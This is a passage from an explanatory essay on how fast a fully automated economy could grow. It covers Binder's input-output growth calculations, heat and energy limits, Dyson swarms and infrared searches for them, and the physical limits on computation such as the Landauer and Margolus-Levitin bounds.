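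Forethought checks whether the Earth could hold enough robots for the trend to go that far. If 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth powered robots at 100 W each, there could be 10^14 of them, a billion times the number of humanoids built so far. Forethought's middle estimate is that the experience gained along the way would shorten the doubling time to a few hours. That is too optimistic, because humanoid robots start from almost nothing and have thirty doublings ahead of them, while power stations are a mature industry and would need only nine doublings to raise humanity's supply to the same 10^16 W. On the same learning curve, those nine doublings would shorten an initial doubling time of one year to about six weeks. Forethought acknowledges that other kinds of capital might hold the robots back.

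The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost any physically possible structure. Small things generally reproduce faster than large ones. Forethought uses animals to bound the speed. Rat populations can double in about six weeks, and fruit fly populations in days. These comparisons show that matter can copy itself that fast, but not that a machine which does so could also make a chip factory.

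### How fast could the economy copy itself?

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), Damon Binder of the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) replaced these rough ratios with a calculation from American government statistics. Input-output tables record what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a tonne of aluminium. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out. If machines did all the work, these figures would determine how fast the economy could grow.

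An economy with a single all-purpose good shows the principle. Suppose that making $100 of the good each year uses up $40 of it as material and another $10 to replace worn-out machines, and requires a stock of machines worth $80. If nobody consumes anything, $50 a year is left for new machines. The stock grows by 50/80, or 0.625 a year, and doubles in 1.1 years. (The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, since the growth compounds continuously.)

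For many industries the same accounts read

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. A gives the materials and services used up per dollar of output, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and B the stock of capital needed. The last term is the new capital needed for every industry to grow at the rate g. If all output is reinvested, only one mix of industries lets them all keep growing at the same rate, and that rate is the highest the economy can sustain. Economists call it the Von Neumann growth rate, after John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it.

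Binder solved this for 398 American industries, using tables from 2017. The fastest-growing mix looks nothing like the present economy. Construction rises from 5 to 20 percent of output and machinery from 1 to 17 percent, while most consumer services disappear. He then added obstacles one at a time:

| Cumulative assumptions | Growth per year, plants run as now | Growth per year, emergency utilisation | Doubling time, emergency utilisation |
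|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction takes time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Emergency utilisation means that plants run around the clock, as in wartime, and stop only for maintenance and similar pauses.

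Labour costs make little difference to the growth rate. At $30 an hour, a robot that works around the clock does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so a $30,000 body pays for itself in six weeks. Binder assumes that a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, a tenth of the middle value Sharma used. On that assumption, a server with eight AI chips can do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. But when Binder made both robots and computing ten times as expensive, the rate still came to 0.46. Commenting as djbinder, he said that growth could be much slower if computing cost a thousand times as much, though he expected that cost to fall quickly.

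Mining costs more as the best ores run out. Mined copper ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains 0.5 percent today. In an economy ten times larger, it would contain about 0.15 percent, close to the point where copper no longer forms separate mineral grains and extracting it takes a hundred to a thousand times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, and iron is plentiful. Oil is a worse problem, since building an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust it. Binder calculated that, ignoring construction delays, an economy running entirely on solar power and batteries at the costs expected for 2030 would grow by 0.45 a year, and one running on nuclear power by 0.50. Both are well below the 0.70 in the table, so the last three rows are optimistic for a world that gives up fossil fuels.

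Delays matter more when the economy grows faster, because a half-built factory ties up resources that could have expanded production elsewhere. The table is based on average waits of a month for equipment and six months for structures. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

The last row comes from a standard economic model of how people weigh consuming now against consuming later, and Binder offers it only as an illustration. Competition might push saving up. If two countries' economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have twice the output of the second after two years.

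The result does not depend on American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries and, after leaving out two with unreliable figures, found rates between 0.39 and 0.68. The rate for the United States was 0.54 in these coarser tables.

### The slow start

Present economies make too few machines to grow at these rates immediately. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder modelled the change from today's mix of industries to the fastest-growing one while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Energy is the slowest essential industry to grow, because it is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand. With half of all output saved and half a year's delay for new capital, energy output takes 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second. With 30 percent saved and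 a year's delay, it still doubles within seven years. Saving more than about 70 percent doesn't help, because the machine-building industries can't expand faster. Tearing down existing buildings for parts gains a few months at most.

On these figures, a lull between a software explosion and an industrial one could last several years. But AI could keep growing before the whole energy supply doubles. Its chips use such a small share of the world's electricity that the first hundredfold increase in their number, two of Forethought's five orders of magnitude, could be powered by diverting electricity from other uses. During that increase, the delay would come from building chip factories.

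### How much faster than a year?

Binder's first calculation kept production methods as they were in 2017, when companies designed everything around expensive human labour. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* he let each industry switch to methods that suit cheap robots and need no new inventions. Factories would need no offices or payroll departments. Equipment would not need to last as long, since an economy that doubles every year grows more than a billionfold in the thirty-year life of a durable machine. Industries could also return to older methods that use more labour and less machinery. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers uses less machinery per tonne than a 2017 mill with five. Changes like this are why the rate at which the American economy could grow with free labour has more than halved since 1947. With these adjustments, Binder puts the maximum growth rate at 1 to 2 a year,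 a doubling time of four to eight months. He expects much less from better management than Forethought does, because only about a third of the productivity gap between plants seems to come from things an AI manager could fix.

Delays would then take over as the main limit. If capital reproduces at a rate a but starts working only after a delay τ, growth settles at the g that satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

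If a is 1 per year and the delay is six months, g is 0.70. If a increases tenfold, to 10 per year, g increases only to 2.65, because each new machine still can't help make others for its first six months.

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* estimates how fast physics would let an economy grow with better technology. Binder bases the estimate on energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, its payback time is ten days, and an economy powered by such panels can't grow faster than 10% a day. Present solar farms need about a year, largely because they are built to survive outdoors for decades. Binder designed a system of thin plastic panels that last one year, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, and found a payback time of about ten days. Once he included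 the energy and time needed to build the factories, the system's shortest doubling time was 16 days. Across his designs, the shortest doubling time ranged from about ten days to a month.

This design, which Binder worked out with help from an AI model, exists only on paper and relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out once the system supplied about 10^14 W, five times humanity's present power use, although other designs might avoid caesium and seawater contains plenty of iodine. Covering all the land on Earth with these panels would yield 6 × 10^15 W. Forethought's estimate of five orders of magnitude from chip production on Earth assumes ten times as much power, so on Binder's figures the estimate should be four.

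### What could stop it

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that more efficient production leads people to produce more, so total energy use keeps rising, and that faster product cycles use up more material. Both would push the economy toward the planet's limits. Binder's industries do need about twice the material and energy for each doubling if their methods stay the same. But his tables already account for what every industry uses, and growth is still fast. So the objection applies more to how large a planet's economy could get than to how quickly it could double.

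The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts an intelligence explosion and faster technological progress, but disputes the growth theory that others use to forecast explosive economic growth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) replies to such critics that his calculation assumes no new ideas, so it doesn't depend on whether ideas get harder to find. The economy in his calculation grows by manufacturing more of its own workers, which requires robots that can do every industrial job. He concedes that current AI is not close to doing everything people can.

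If machines could never do some of the work, a shortage of human workers could limit growth. Binder argues that if one task in twenty still needed humans, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then. His argument is good for the next few decades of economic growth but weaker for very large minds, because a factor of 20 is only 1.3 orders of magnitude.

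Governments could also forbid the robots. Binder thinks at least one would allow them, since the profits would be enormous and any country that held back would fall behind. This is a political argument, and the input-output tables neither support nor weaken it. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That is a fair reading of all four parts, which assume full automation and work out what could follow.

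Chips are the most important gap in the calculation for the growth of minds. Binder doubts that they would be a bottleneck, because they make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and an economy can expand a slow industry in advance. He admits that a shortage could be hidden inside one of the larger sectors in his tables, and that he has not looked into this in detail. He also writes in the fourth part that chips, robots and vehicles need much longer supply chains than solar panels and might grow more slowly. If chips did grow more slowly, an economy could double its steel and electricity every few weeks while its computing power doubled much less often.

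## How could the energy supply grow from a planet's to a star's?

However fast factories and computers can multiply, they need power, and a planet's supply is limited. Humanity now uses 2 × 10^13 W. Reaching Type I, 500 times that, takes nine doublings from today's level, and reaching the Sun's full output of 3.8 × 10^26 W takes 44.

Humanity's power use has grown by about 2.5 percent a year on average since 1964. Growth has slowed over that time, so a fair round figure for the present is 2 percent a year, which doubles power use every 35 years. At the other extreme, Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates a doubling time of 1.2 years for an automated economy.

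| Target | Power (W) | Doublings from today | Years at 2 percent a year | Years at a doubling every 1.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 10^16 | 9 | 310 | 11 |
| All sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.74 × 10^17 | 13 | 460 | 16 |
| The Sun's full output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 44 | 1,540 | 53 |

The 53 years in the last column depend on several assumptions:

- Binder's conditions already hold: full automation, plants that run around the clock, no consumption and the fastest-growing mix of industries. With the consumption in Binder's illustration, the total would be 97 years.
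- The power supply grows as fast as everything else.
- Industry works as well in space as it does in the United States.

The last assumption is the weakest. Thirty-one of the 44 doublings would come after the economy's energy use had exceeded all the sunlight that reaches Earth, but Binder's tables describe industry on the ground, not factories orbiting the Sun.

### Why a planet overheats

Nearly all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat. If a Type I civilisation released 10^16 W of heat beyond what Earth already absorbs from the Sun, it would add about 20 W per square metre across Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres. That is about five times the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which adds just under 4 W per square metre. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3 °C of warming. Five times that is 15 °C, although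 the response might not stay proportional over such a range.

Humanity's present power use releases only about 0.04 W of heat per square metre of Earth's surface. After fewer than seven doublings, however, it would match the warming effect of doubled carbon dioxide. Those doublings would take about 230 years at 2 percent growth, or eight years at Binder's rate. Heat would therefore become a serious problem well before Type I.

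"New" heat is heat that the Earth's surface would not otherwise have received. Fossil fuels, nuclear fission, fusion and power beamed down from satellites all add it. A solar panel adds none if it captures sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. The electricity it produces becomes heat wherever people use it, but the planet's total stays the same.

Solar power avoids adding heat only where the surface is already dark. If sand absorbs 60 of every 100 watts of sunlight and a panel laid over it absorbs 90, the planet absorbs an extra 30 watts, more than the 25 the panel delivers as electricity. Over dark ocean, the same panel would add almost no heat. Land area also limits solar power. Binder estimates that covering all the land with panels would supply 6 × 10^15 W, a little below Type I.

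Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A computer in space could collect some of the rest, radiate its heat away from the planet and send back to Earth only its results, which carry very little energy. This is the main physical reason to expect that growth much beyond Type I would have to happen in space.

### Computing in orbit

Companies have begun to plan for this on a small scale. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a research project to put its AI chips on solar-powered satellites that communicate by laser. Google described an example cluster of 81 satellites with a radius of about a kilometre, and planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027.

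In January 2026, SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, which it described as a first step towards a Kardashev Type II civilisation. SpaceX calculated that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of capacity annually.

Gurses puts the average electricity use of the world's data centres in 2025 at 55 gigawatts. A year of such launches would add nearly twice that. But at a steady 100 gigawatts a year, reaching Type I would take 100,000 years, even if no satellite ever wore out.

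Cooling a satellite is harder than people might expect, because no air or water carries heat away in a vacuum and the satellite has to radiate it. An ideal surface at absolute temperature T radiates σT^4 watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. At 300 K, about room temperature, each side of a panel radiates 460 W per square metre. A flat radiator using both sides would therefore need an area of about 110 square metres to cool 100 kilowatts of computing and just over a square kilometre to cool a gigawatt. Heat arriving from the Sun and Earth would increase both areas. Running the radiator at 350 K would nearly halve them.

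The solar panels would be bigger than the radiators. Sunlight near Earth delivers 1,360 W per square metre, so panels with 25 percent efficiency would have to cover almost 300 square metres to supply 100 kilowatts. This is physically possible, but SpaceX would have to build panels, radiators and computers that weigh no more than one tonne in total.

### Taking Mercury apart

Launching collectors from Earth at a fixed rate adds power at a steady rate. For exponential growth, the collectors in space have to power the production of more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated in *Eternity in six hours* how quickly this could happen if machines mined the planet Mercury.

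A Dyson swarm is made of separate collectors orbiting a star, so unlike a solid shell it needs no strong structure to hold it together. Light mirrors would focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. A sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of 4.2 × 10^22 square metres. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over that area, would give 3.9 kg per square metre, about the mass of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

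The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight collected becomes usable power on the planet and that a tenth of this power lifts material into space. They also assume that half of the material is suitable for collectors and that making and positioning them takes five years.

On these figures, a collector would take three days to generate the energy used to make it (its energy payback time). Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, but only a tenth of the power goes to lifting, so each kilogram lifted uses 90 megajoules in all. A square metre of collector needs nearly 8 kg of raw material, so making it takes about 700 megajoules. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, it would supply about 3,000 W of usable power.

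A collector would return the energy used to make it in three days, so the swarm's growth rate would depend mainly on the five-year delay before each collector starts work. With these figures, Binder's formula for delayed growth gives a rate of about 1 per year, which means the swarm would double every eight or nine months. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own calculation, which starts from the single square kilometre, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years, and most of its mass is removed in the last four. On their assumptions, the final collectors would start work about five years later.

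Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details matter little once the feedback works. This is true of the first array's size, since starting with one a thousand times smaller would add only about seven years. The delay matters more, because if it were ten years instead of five, each doubling would take about 15 months.

Heat is a more serious objection. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that Mercury's core might be hard to cool, but they don't account for the heat released by the work in their timetable. Lifting the whole planet takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If the launchers produced waste heat equal to even a tenth of that during the last four years, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 4,300 K to radiate it away, unless the departing material carried the heat off. The nine-tenths of the power not used for lifting, about 80 megajoules per kilogram, would be several times what it takes to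 vaporise rock. Most of the processing would have to happen away from the planet, or the project would have to go much more slowly.

Thinner collectors would need less material. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely design is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts. Covering the whole sphere with an iron film that thin could take a thousandth of Mercury's mass. The struts, heat engines and radiators would add mass, but the builders might not need to dismantle most of the planet.

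The 31 years also exclude the time needed to develop the necessary AI and self-replicating machines, which Armstrong and Sandberg expect within the next few millennia. They assume that people can eventually automate any task and copy anything found in nature, including self-replication.

*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) estimates slower growth for a swarm of satellites built and launched from factories on Mars. The swarm sends part of its power back to Mars to support more launchers. If 10 percent goes back, growth does not become exponential within 125 years. At 30 percent, it becomes exponential only after 115 years. If 99 percent goes back for decades, which is as much a political assumption as a technical one, the swarm supplies between 10^13 and 10^14 W after about 45 years, or roughly half to five times humanity's present use.

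Even a finished swarm would have to get rid of its heat. If it captured all the Sun's light at Mercury's distance, its outer surface would reach about 630 K, far too hot for ordinary computers. Radiating the same power at room temperature would take about 20 times the area, which means a sphere slightly larger than Mars's orbit. *The Search for Technosignatures* suggests that the builders would probably live outside their swarm, because its waste heat could make the inner planets uninhabitable.

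### Why growth slows beyond one star

A civilisation that had captured all the Sun's light and still doubled its power every 1.2 years would need a second Sun 1.2 years later. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away. By the time a signal sent at light speed arrived there, the civilisation would need 11 Suns.

Slower growth only postpones the problem. At 2 percent a year, the civilisation would need the power output of 400 million Suns after a thousand years. There are only around ten million stars within a thousand light years, and most are dimmer than the Sun.

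The number of stars an expanding civilisation can reach cannot grow exponentially forever, because nothing travels faster than light. After t years, the civilisation can have reached at most the stars within t light years, a sphere whose volume is proportional to t^3. Doubling that volume requires t to grow by 26 percent, so after 100 years the next doubling takes 26 years, and after 10,000 years it takes 2,600. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, so it eventually overtakes growth proportional to t^3. In practice the number of reachable stars would grow even more slowly, because ships travel below the speed of light and the Milky Way is a fairly flat disc.

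A civilisation could try to get more power from its own star by extracting hydrogen and fusing it faster than the star does, but this would use up the fuel sooner. The Sun has enough hydrogen in its core for about five billion more years at its present output. If consumption started at that rate and doubled every 1.2 years, the same fuel would last 38 years.

The energy needed to launch probes to other galaxies need not be a serious obstacle. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine self-copying machines that weigh 30 grams each, about what a large acorn plus a set of tools might weigh. They calculate that a complete swarm could launch two fusion-powered probes towards each of 760 million galaxies, at 80 percent of the speed of light, with about six hours of the swarm's energy output. If each machine weighed 500 tonnes, which they consider a conservative upper limit, the launches would take 11,400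 years of that output.

Even if launching probes takes little energy, the journeys are long, and the expansion of the universe eventually puts distant galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched now could reach about four billion galaxies at 99 percent of the speed of light, but only a little over 100 million at 50 percent. Power could keep growing for billions of years, but the explosive growth would end once power reached about the output of one star.

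### Searching for other civilisations' heat

A swarm that absorbs starlight has to release the energy as heat. At temperatures between about 100 and 600 K, that heat appears as mid-infrared light, which telescopes can detect without the builders' cooperation. Astronomers have searched for it around single stars and across whole galaxies.

Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, surveyed about 100,000 galaxies with data from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky in infrared. They found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into mid-infrared heat. Only 50 galaxies were bright enough in infrared for the share to exceed 50 percent. Natural dust can produce the same effect, and the 50 include Arp 220, a well-known dusty galaxy.

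This result rules out galaxy-wide civilisations that use nearly all the starlight, but not every Type III civilisation. Type III on the index means 10^36 W, only 2.5 percent of the output of the galaxy in Kardashev's example. In a dusty spiral galaxy, that much extra heat would be easy to miss. Griffith and colleagues think a few percent would stand out in elliptical galaxies with little dust.

Searches around single stars go back to IRAS, an earlier infrared satellite. One series of studies found no nearly complete Dyson spheres around 365 Sun-like stars within about 80 light years. Another search covered 11,000 infrared sources and found a few weak candidates, most of which resembled ordinary dusty stars. Astronomers have also looked for structures that dim a star by passing in front of it. Dust almost certainly causes the irregular dimming of Boyajian's star, which prompted much discussion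 of such structures.

The most promising recent candidates came from *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), which searched about five million stars within roughly a thousand light years and found seven with unexplained infrared light. All seven were M dwarfs, small red stars much dimmer than the Sun. Structures that intercepted between 7 and 17 percent of each star's light could have explained the measurements. Each would have intercepted about 10^24 W, a K of 1.8.

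In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) then examined the seven stars and three similar ones. They looked like ordinary mature M dwarfs. The available spectra showed no signs that the stars were young, which would have explained a disc of dust, so the source of the infrared light remained unclear.

Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope explained two of them. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that a distant galaxy appears about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each of the two stars. WISE could not separate objects so close together, because its images blur over 6 to 12 arcseconds at these wavelengths. A Dyson sphere at the estimated temperature would have appeared less than about 0.01 arcseconds across, so neither galaxy's light could have come from a structure around the star. The stars showed no clear sign of extra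 infrared light.

The search, though careful, may have missed this because it underestimated how many stars have a bright galaxy behind them. Suazo and colleagues estimated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitably bright one there by chance. They applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three false candidates. But some stars may have been in that group only because a background galaxy added its light. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues consider that figure unrealistic too, since other checks would have removed many of these cases, but a sample this large clearly contains many rare coincidences.

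The other candidates probably have similar explanations. Zackrisson and colleagues cite a study that found most of them at slightly different positions in visible and infrared light, an effect a background galaxy would produce. Several also have radio emission nearby, which M dwarfs rarely produce. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that dust-covered galaxies are common enough to account for all seven original candidates. The Webb telescope has confirmed this kind of explanation for only two, but none of the seven is now good evidence of a Dyson sphere.

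A search that finds nothing can only limit how common detectable swarms are. A swarm that covers a small part of its star gives off too little heat to distinguish from dust, and one that radiates well below 100 K would be faint at the wavelengths WISE observed. IFLScience reports a calculation by Brian Lacki, an astronomer with the search programme Breakthrough Listen, that even if every star had intelligent life at some point, people would be unlikely to see its structures unless the structures lasted for many millions of years.

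Corbet proposes that civilisations exist but stop growing far below Type II, because the technology is impossible or because nobody needs so much power. He points out that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. This is weak evidence about civilisations that run on machines, because their demand for power need not depend on the number of people or their comfort.

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. The absence of such probes suggests that expanding civilisations are very rare, or that something usually prevents or discourages expansion. If the reason is that intelligent life almost never arises, the failed searches are no evidence that building a swarm is difficult.

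## What is the most computation that physics allows?

A complete swarm of collectors around the Sun would supply 3.8 × 10^26 W. Several physical limits determine how much computation that power could support. Thermodynamics sets the minimum heat a computer must release for each bit it erases. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with a given energy can change, and how much information it can hold. The temperature of the universe affects how many bits a computer can ever erase with a fixed store of energy. The resulting estimates range from 10^42 to more than 10^50 operations per second, partly because they count different things.

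### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A computer erases a bit by setting it to 0, whatever its value was before. Afterward, nothing in the memory shows whether the bit had been 0 or 1. The microscopic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so the difference must survive somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of the surrounding atoms, as heat.

The minimum amount of heat follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A bit that could equally well be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. After the erasure it has only one possible state and an entropy of zero. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which gives

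Q ≥ kT ln 2

This is the Landauer limit, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. At 300 K, about room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 J per erasure, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Gurses cites an experiment by Bérut and colleagues, who forced a microscopic bead into one of two positions and came closer to the limit when they did it more slowly.

Refrigerating the chip doesn't get around the limit, because pumping its heat to a warmer radiator takes at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

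Fast, reliable switches usually need more energy than the Landauer limit. A bit holds its value only if an energy barrier separates its two states, and even then thermal motion occasionally flips it. Gurses calculates that holding a bit for one second takes a barrier of about 30 kT, and holding it for roughly the age of the universe takes 71 kT. A switch that dissipates 71 kT at every operation uses about a hundred times the Landauer limit. This loss comes from the switch's design and isn't required by physics, because a switch that moves slowly enough can recover most of the energy.

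### A computer around the Sun

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 joules per second. Computers that used all of this energy and released their heat at 300 K could erase up to 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule, or about 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second.

Robert Bradbury's estimate for a star-sized computer was far lower. He proposed a Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells around a star, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Gurses reports his figure as 10^42 operations per second, from 10^26 W at 10^-16 J per operation. The energy per operation came from Eric Drexler's design for a computer made of molecular rods that slide and block one another. It is 35,000 times the Landauer limit at 300 K, which accounts for most of the difference. Bradbury was also counting processor operations, each of which sets many bits, so the energy per bit was less than 35,000 times the limit.

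Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, applied the Landauer limit directly, and Gurses gives the result as about 10^47 operations per second. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, then corrected the formula to

rate = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

Here L is the star's power, T the temperature of the shell and T* the temperature of the star's surface. The 4/3 appears because a joule of thermal radiation carries a third more entropy than a joule of heat passed to an object at the same temperature. The last factor accounts for the entropy that arrives with the starlight, which the shell must also get rid of. For the Sun and a shell at 300 K, the formula gives 1.7 × 10^47 erasures per second, 26 percent more than the simple calculation.

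Wright also found that nesting the shells gains nothing at the Landauer limit. Apart from constants, a shell's rate is 1/T − 1/T*. Put an inner shell at temperature T1 inside an outer one at T2, and their rates add up to

(1/T1 − 1/T*) + (1/T2 − 1/T1) = 1/T2 − 1/T*

With ideal engines, the two shells together can do exactly as much computation as the outer shell could alone. If the engines are less than ideal, adding the inner shell reduces the total.

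Bradbury's computers would be different because they use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit. If an operation uses 10^-16 J at any temperature, the number of operations depends on how much work the shells extract, and they can extract work from the same energy several times. On Wright's figures, shells at 1,000 K and 300 K would together extract work equal to about 1.5 times the star's output. Five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K, would extract nearly 3.6 times the star's output. Nesting therefore makes up for inefficient computers, and would become less useful as computers improved.

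### The price of running colder

Since the heat per erasure is proportional to temperature, a colder shell can do more with the same sunlight. But a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. To get ten times the erasures per joule, the shell has to run at a tenth of the temperature, where each square metre radiates a ten-thousandth as much. It then needs 10,000 times the area and 100 times the radius. The table applies this to the Sun, with radii in astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and without Wright's corrections:

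| Shell temperature | Erasures per second | Radius (AU) | Area relative to the 300 K shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.3 × 10^47 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 100 K | 4 × 10^47 | 15 | 81 |
| 30 K | 1.3 × 10^48 | 170 | 10,000 |
| 3 K | 1.3 × 10^49 | 30,000 | 300 million |

The 3 K shell in the last row must be larger than the fourth-power rule alone implies. The sky is at 2.7 K, so the shell absorbs almost two-thirds as much heat as it radiates. Its radius would be about half a light year.

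Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at 1 AU would need roughly the mass of the Earth. A shell of the same thickness at 170 AU would need about 30,000 Earth masses, more than sixty times the mass of all the planets together. Reducing the thickness to a thousandth of a millimetre would lower that to three Earth masses, but would leave very little material for computers or carrying heat to the surface. If the thickness stays the same, doubling the mass of a large shell raises its computing rate by only 19 percent.

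Wright therefore expects builders to prefer small, hot structures. Someone with enough material for only one satellite should put it as close to the star as its parts can survive, because the extra sunlight outweighs the lost efficiency. Even builders with enough material to surround the star would soon gain little from adding more.

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, was more optimistic about cold shells. He calculated a best temperature of 6 K, a radius of 6.8 × 10^14 m (about 4,500 AU), and a rate of 1.2 × 10^50 erasures per second. However, his formulas give a rate of about 3.5 × 10^48, roughly 35 times lower. He also considered a shell of that size far too large to be practical.

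Heat also limits how tightly a computer can be packed. A solid spherical computer produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so larger ones run hotter. By Sandberg's formula, a sphere that produces one watt per cubic metre can be 22 km in radius before its surface reaches 600 K. At a kilowatt per cubic metre, the maximum radius is 22 metres. Large radiators connected by pipes would allow a bigger machine, since a sphere is the worst shape for cooling.

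### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. If the computer also keeps the inputs, it loses no information and could in principle run the step backwards, so the step need not release any minimum amount of heat.

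Keeping every input would soon fill the memory. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett found a way to avoid this. The computer works forwards and saves all its intermediate results, copies the answer to a blank part of its memory, and then runs the calculation backwards. That returns the working memory to its original state without erasing anything. The method takes more steps and somewhat more memory than an ordinary program.

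Reversible computing, as this is called, could raise the ceiling enormously. If only one step in a million ended in an erasure, the same sunlight and radiators would support a million times as many steps, or about 10^53 per second around the Sun. Three remaining costs determine how much of this gain is real:

- Errors. Correcting an error turns several possible wrong states into one right one, which is an erasure. The chance of an error falls steeply as the barrier between a bit's states rises. For a barrier of 10^-19 J, about the strength of a molecular bond, the thermal factor is e^-24 at 300 K, or 3 × 10^-11. Halving the temperature squares it, to 10^-21.
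- Inputs and outputs. Each new result needs blank memory, and blanking a used bit costs kT ln 2. A computer that observes the outside world also takes in information that it can't undo, because it can't run the world backwards. Sandberg suggests that a very large mind might choose to ignore the outside world.
- Speed. Pushing a bit quickly from one state to the other wastes energy, much as stirring a liquid quickly does. In the simplest designs the loss per step is proportional to speed, so twice as many machines running at half the speed would do the same work with half the heat.

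Reversible computing therefore uses less energy but requires more hardware. Nobody knows how many erasures per step a large, useful reversible computer would need, so the figure of one in a million is only an illustration.

Gurses cites existing superconducting logic that uses 1.4 × 10^-21 J per junction, half the Landauer limit at room temperature. But it runs at 4.2 K, where that energy is about 35 times the limit. Including refrigeration, an operation takes between 10^-19 and 10^-16 J, well above the room-temperature limit.

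Quantum computers are another example. Their basic logical steps are reversible, but their bits are so fragile that they need constant error correction. Gurses estimates that a projected machine with 20 million quantum bits would use about 10^-5 J each time it reset one of them, more than 10^15 times the Landauer limit.

### How fast can matter compute?

Even a computer that released no heat at all could not run infinitely fast. A computing step has to take the machine from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from it. In quantum mechanics, a system with more energy can make such changes faster. The Margolus-Levitin theorem puts the shortest possible time at

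t = πħ / 2E

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The maximum number of steps per second is therefore 2E/πħ.

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², a kilogram is equivalent to 9.0 × 10^16 J. Dividing twice that energy by πħ, which is 3.3 × 10^-34 J·s, gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 steps per second.

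That is about 4,000 times the number of erasures per second that the Sun's whole output could power at 300 K. Lloyd's figure can be higher because it counts reversible steps, which can reuse the same energy and so need no continuous supply.

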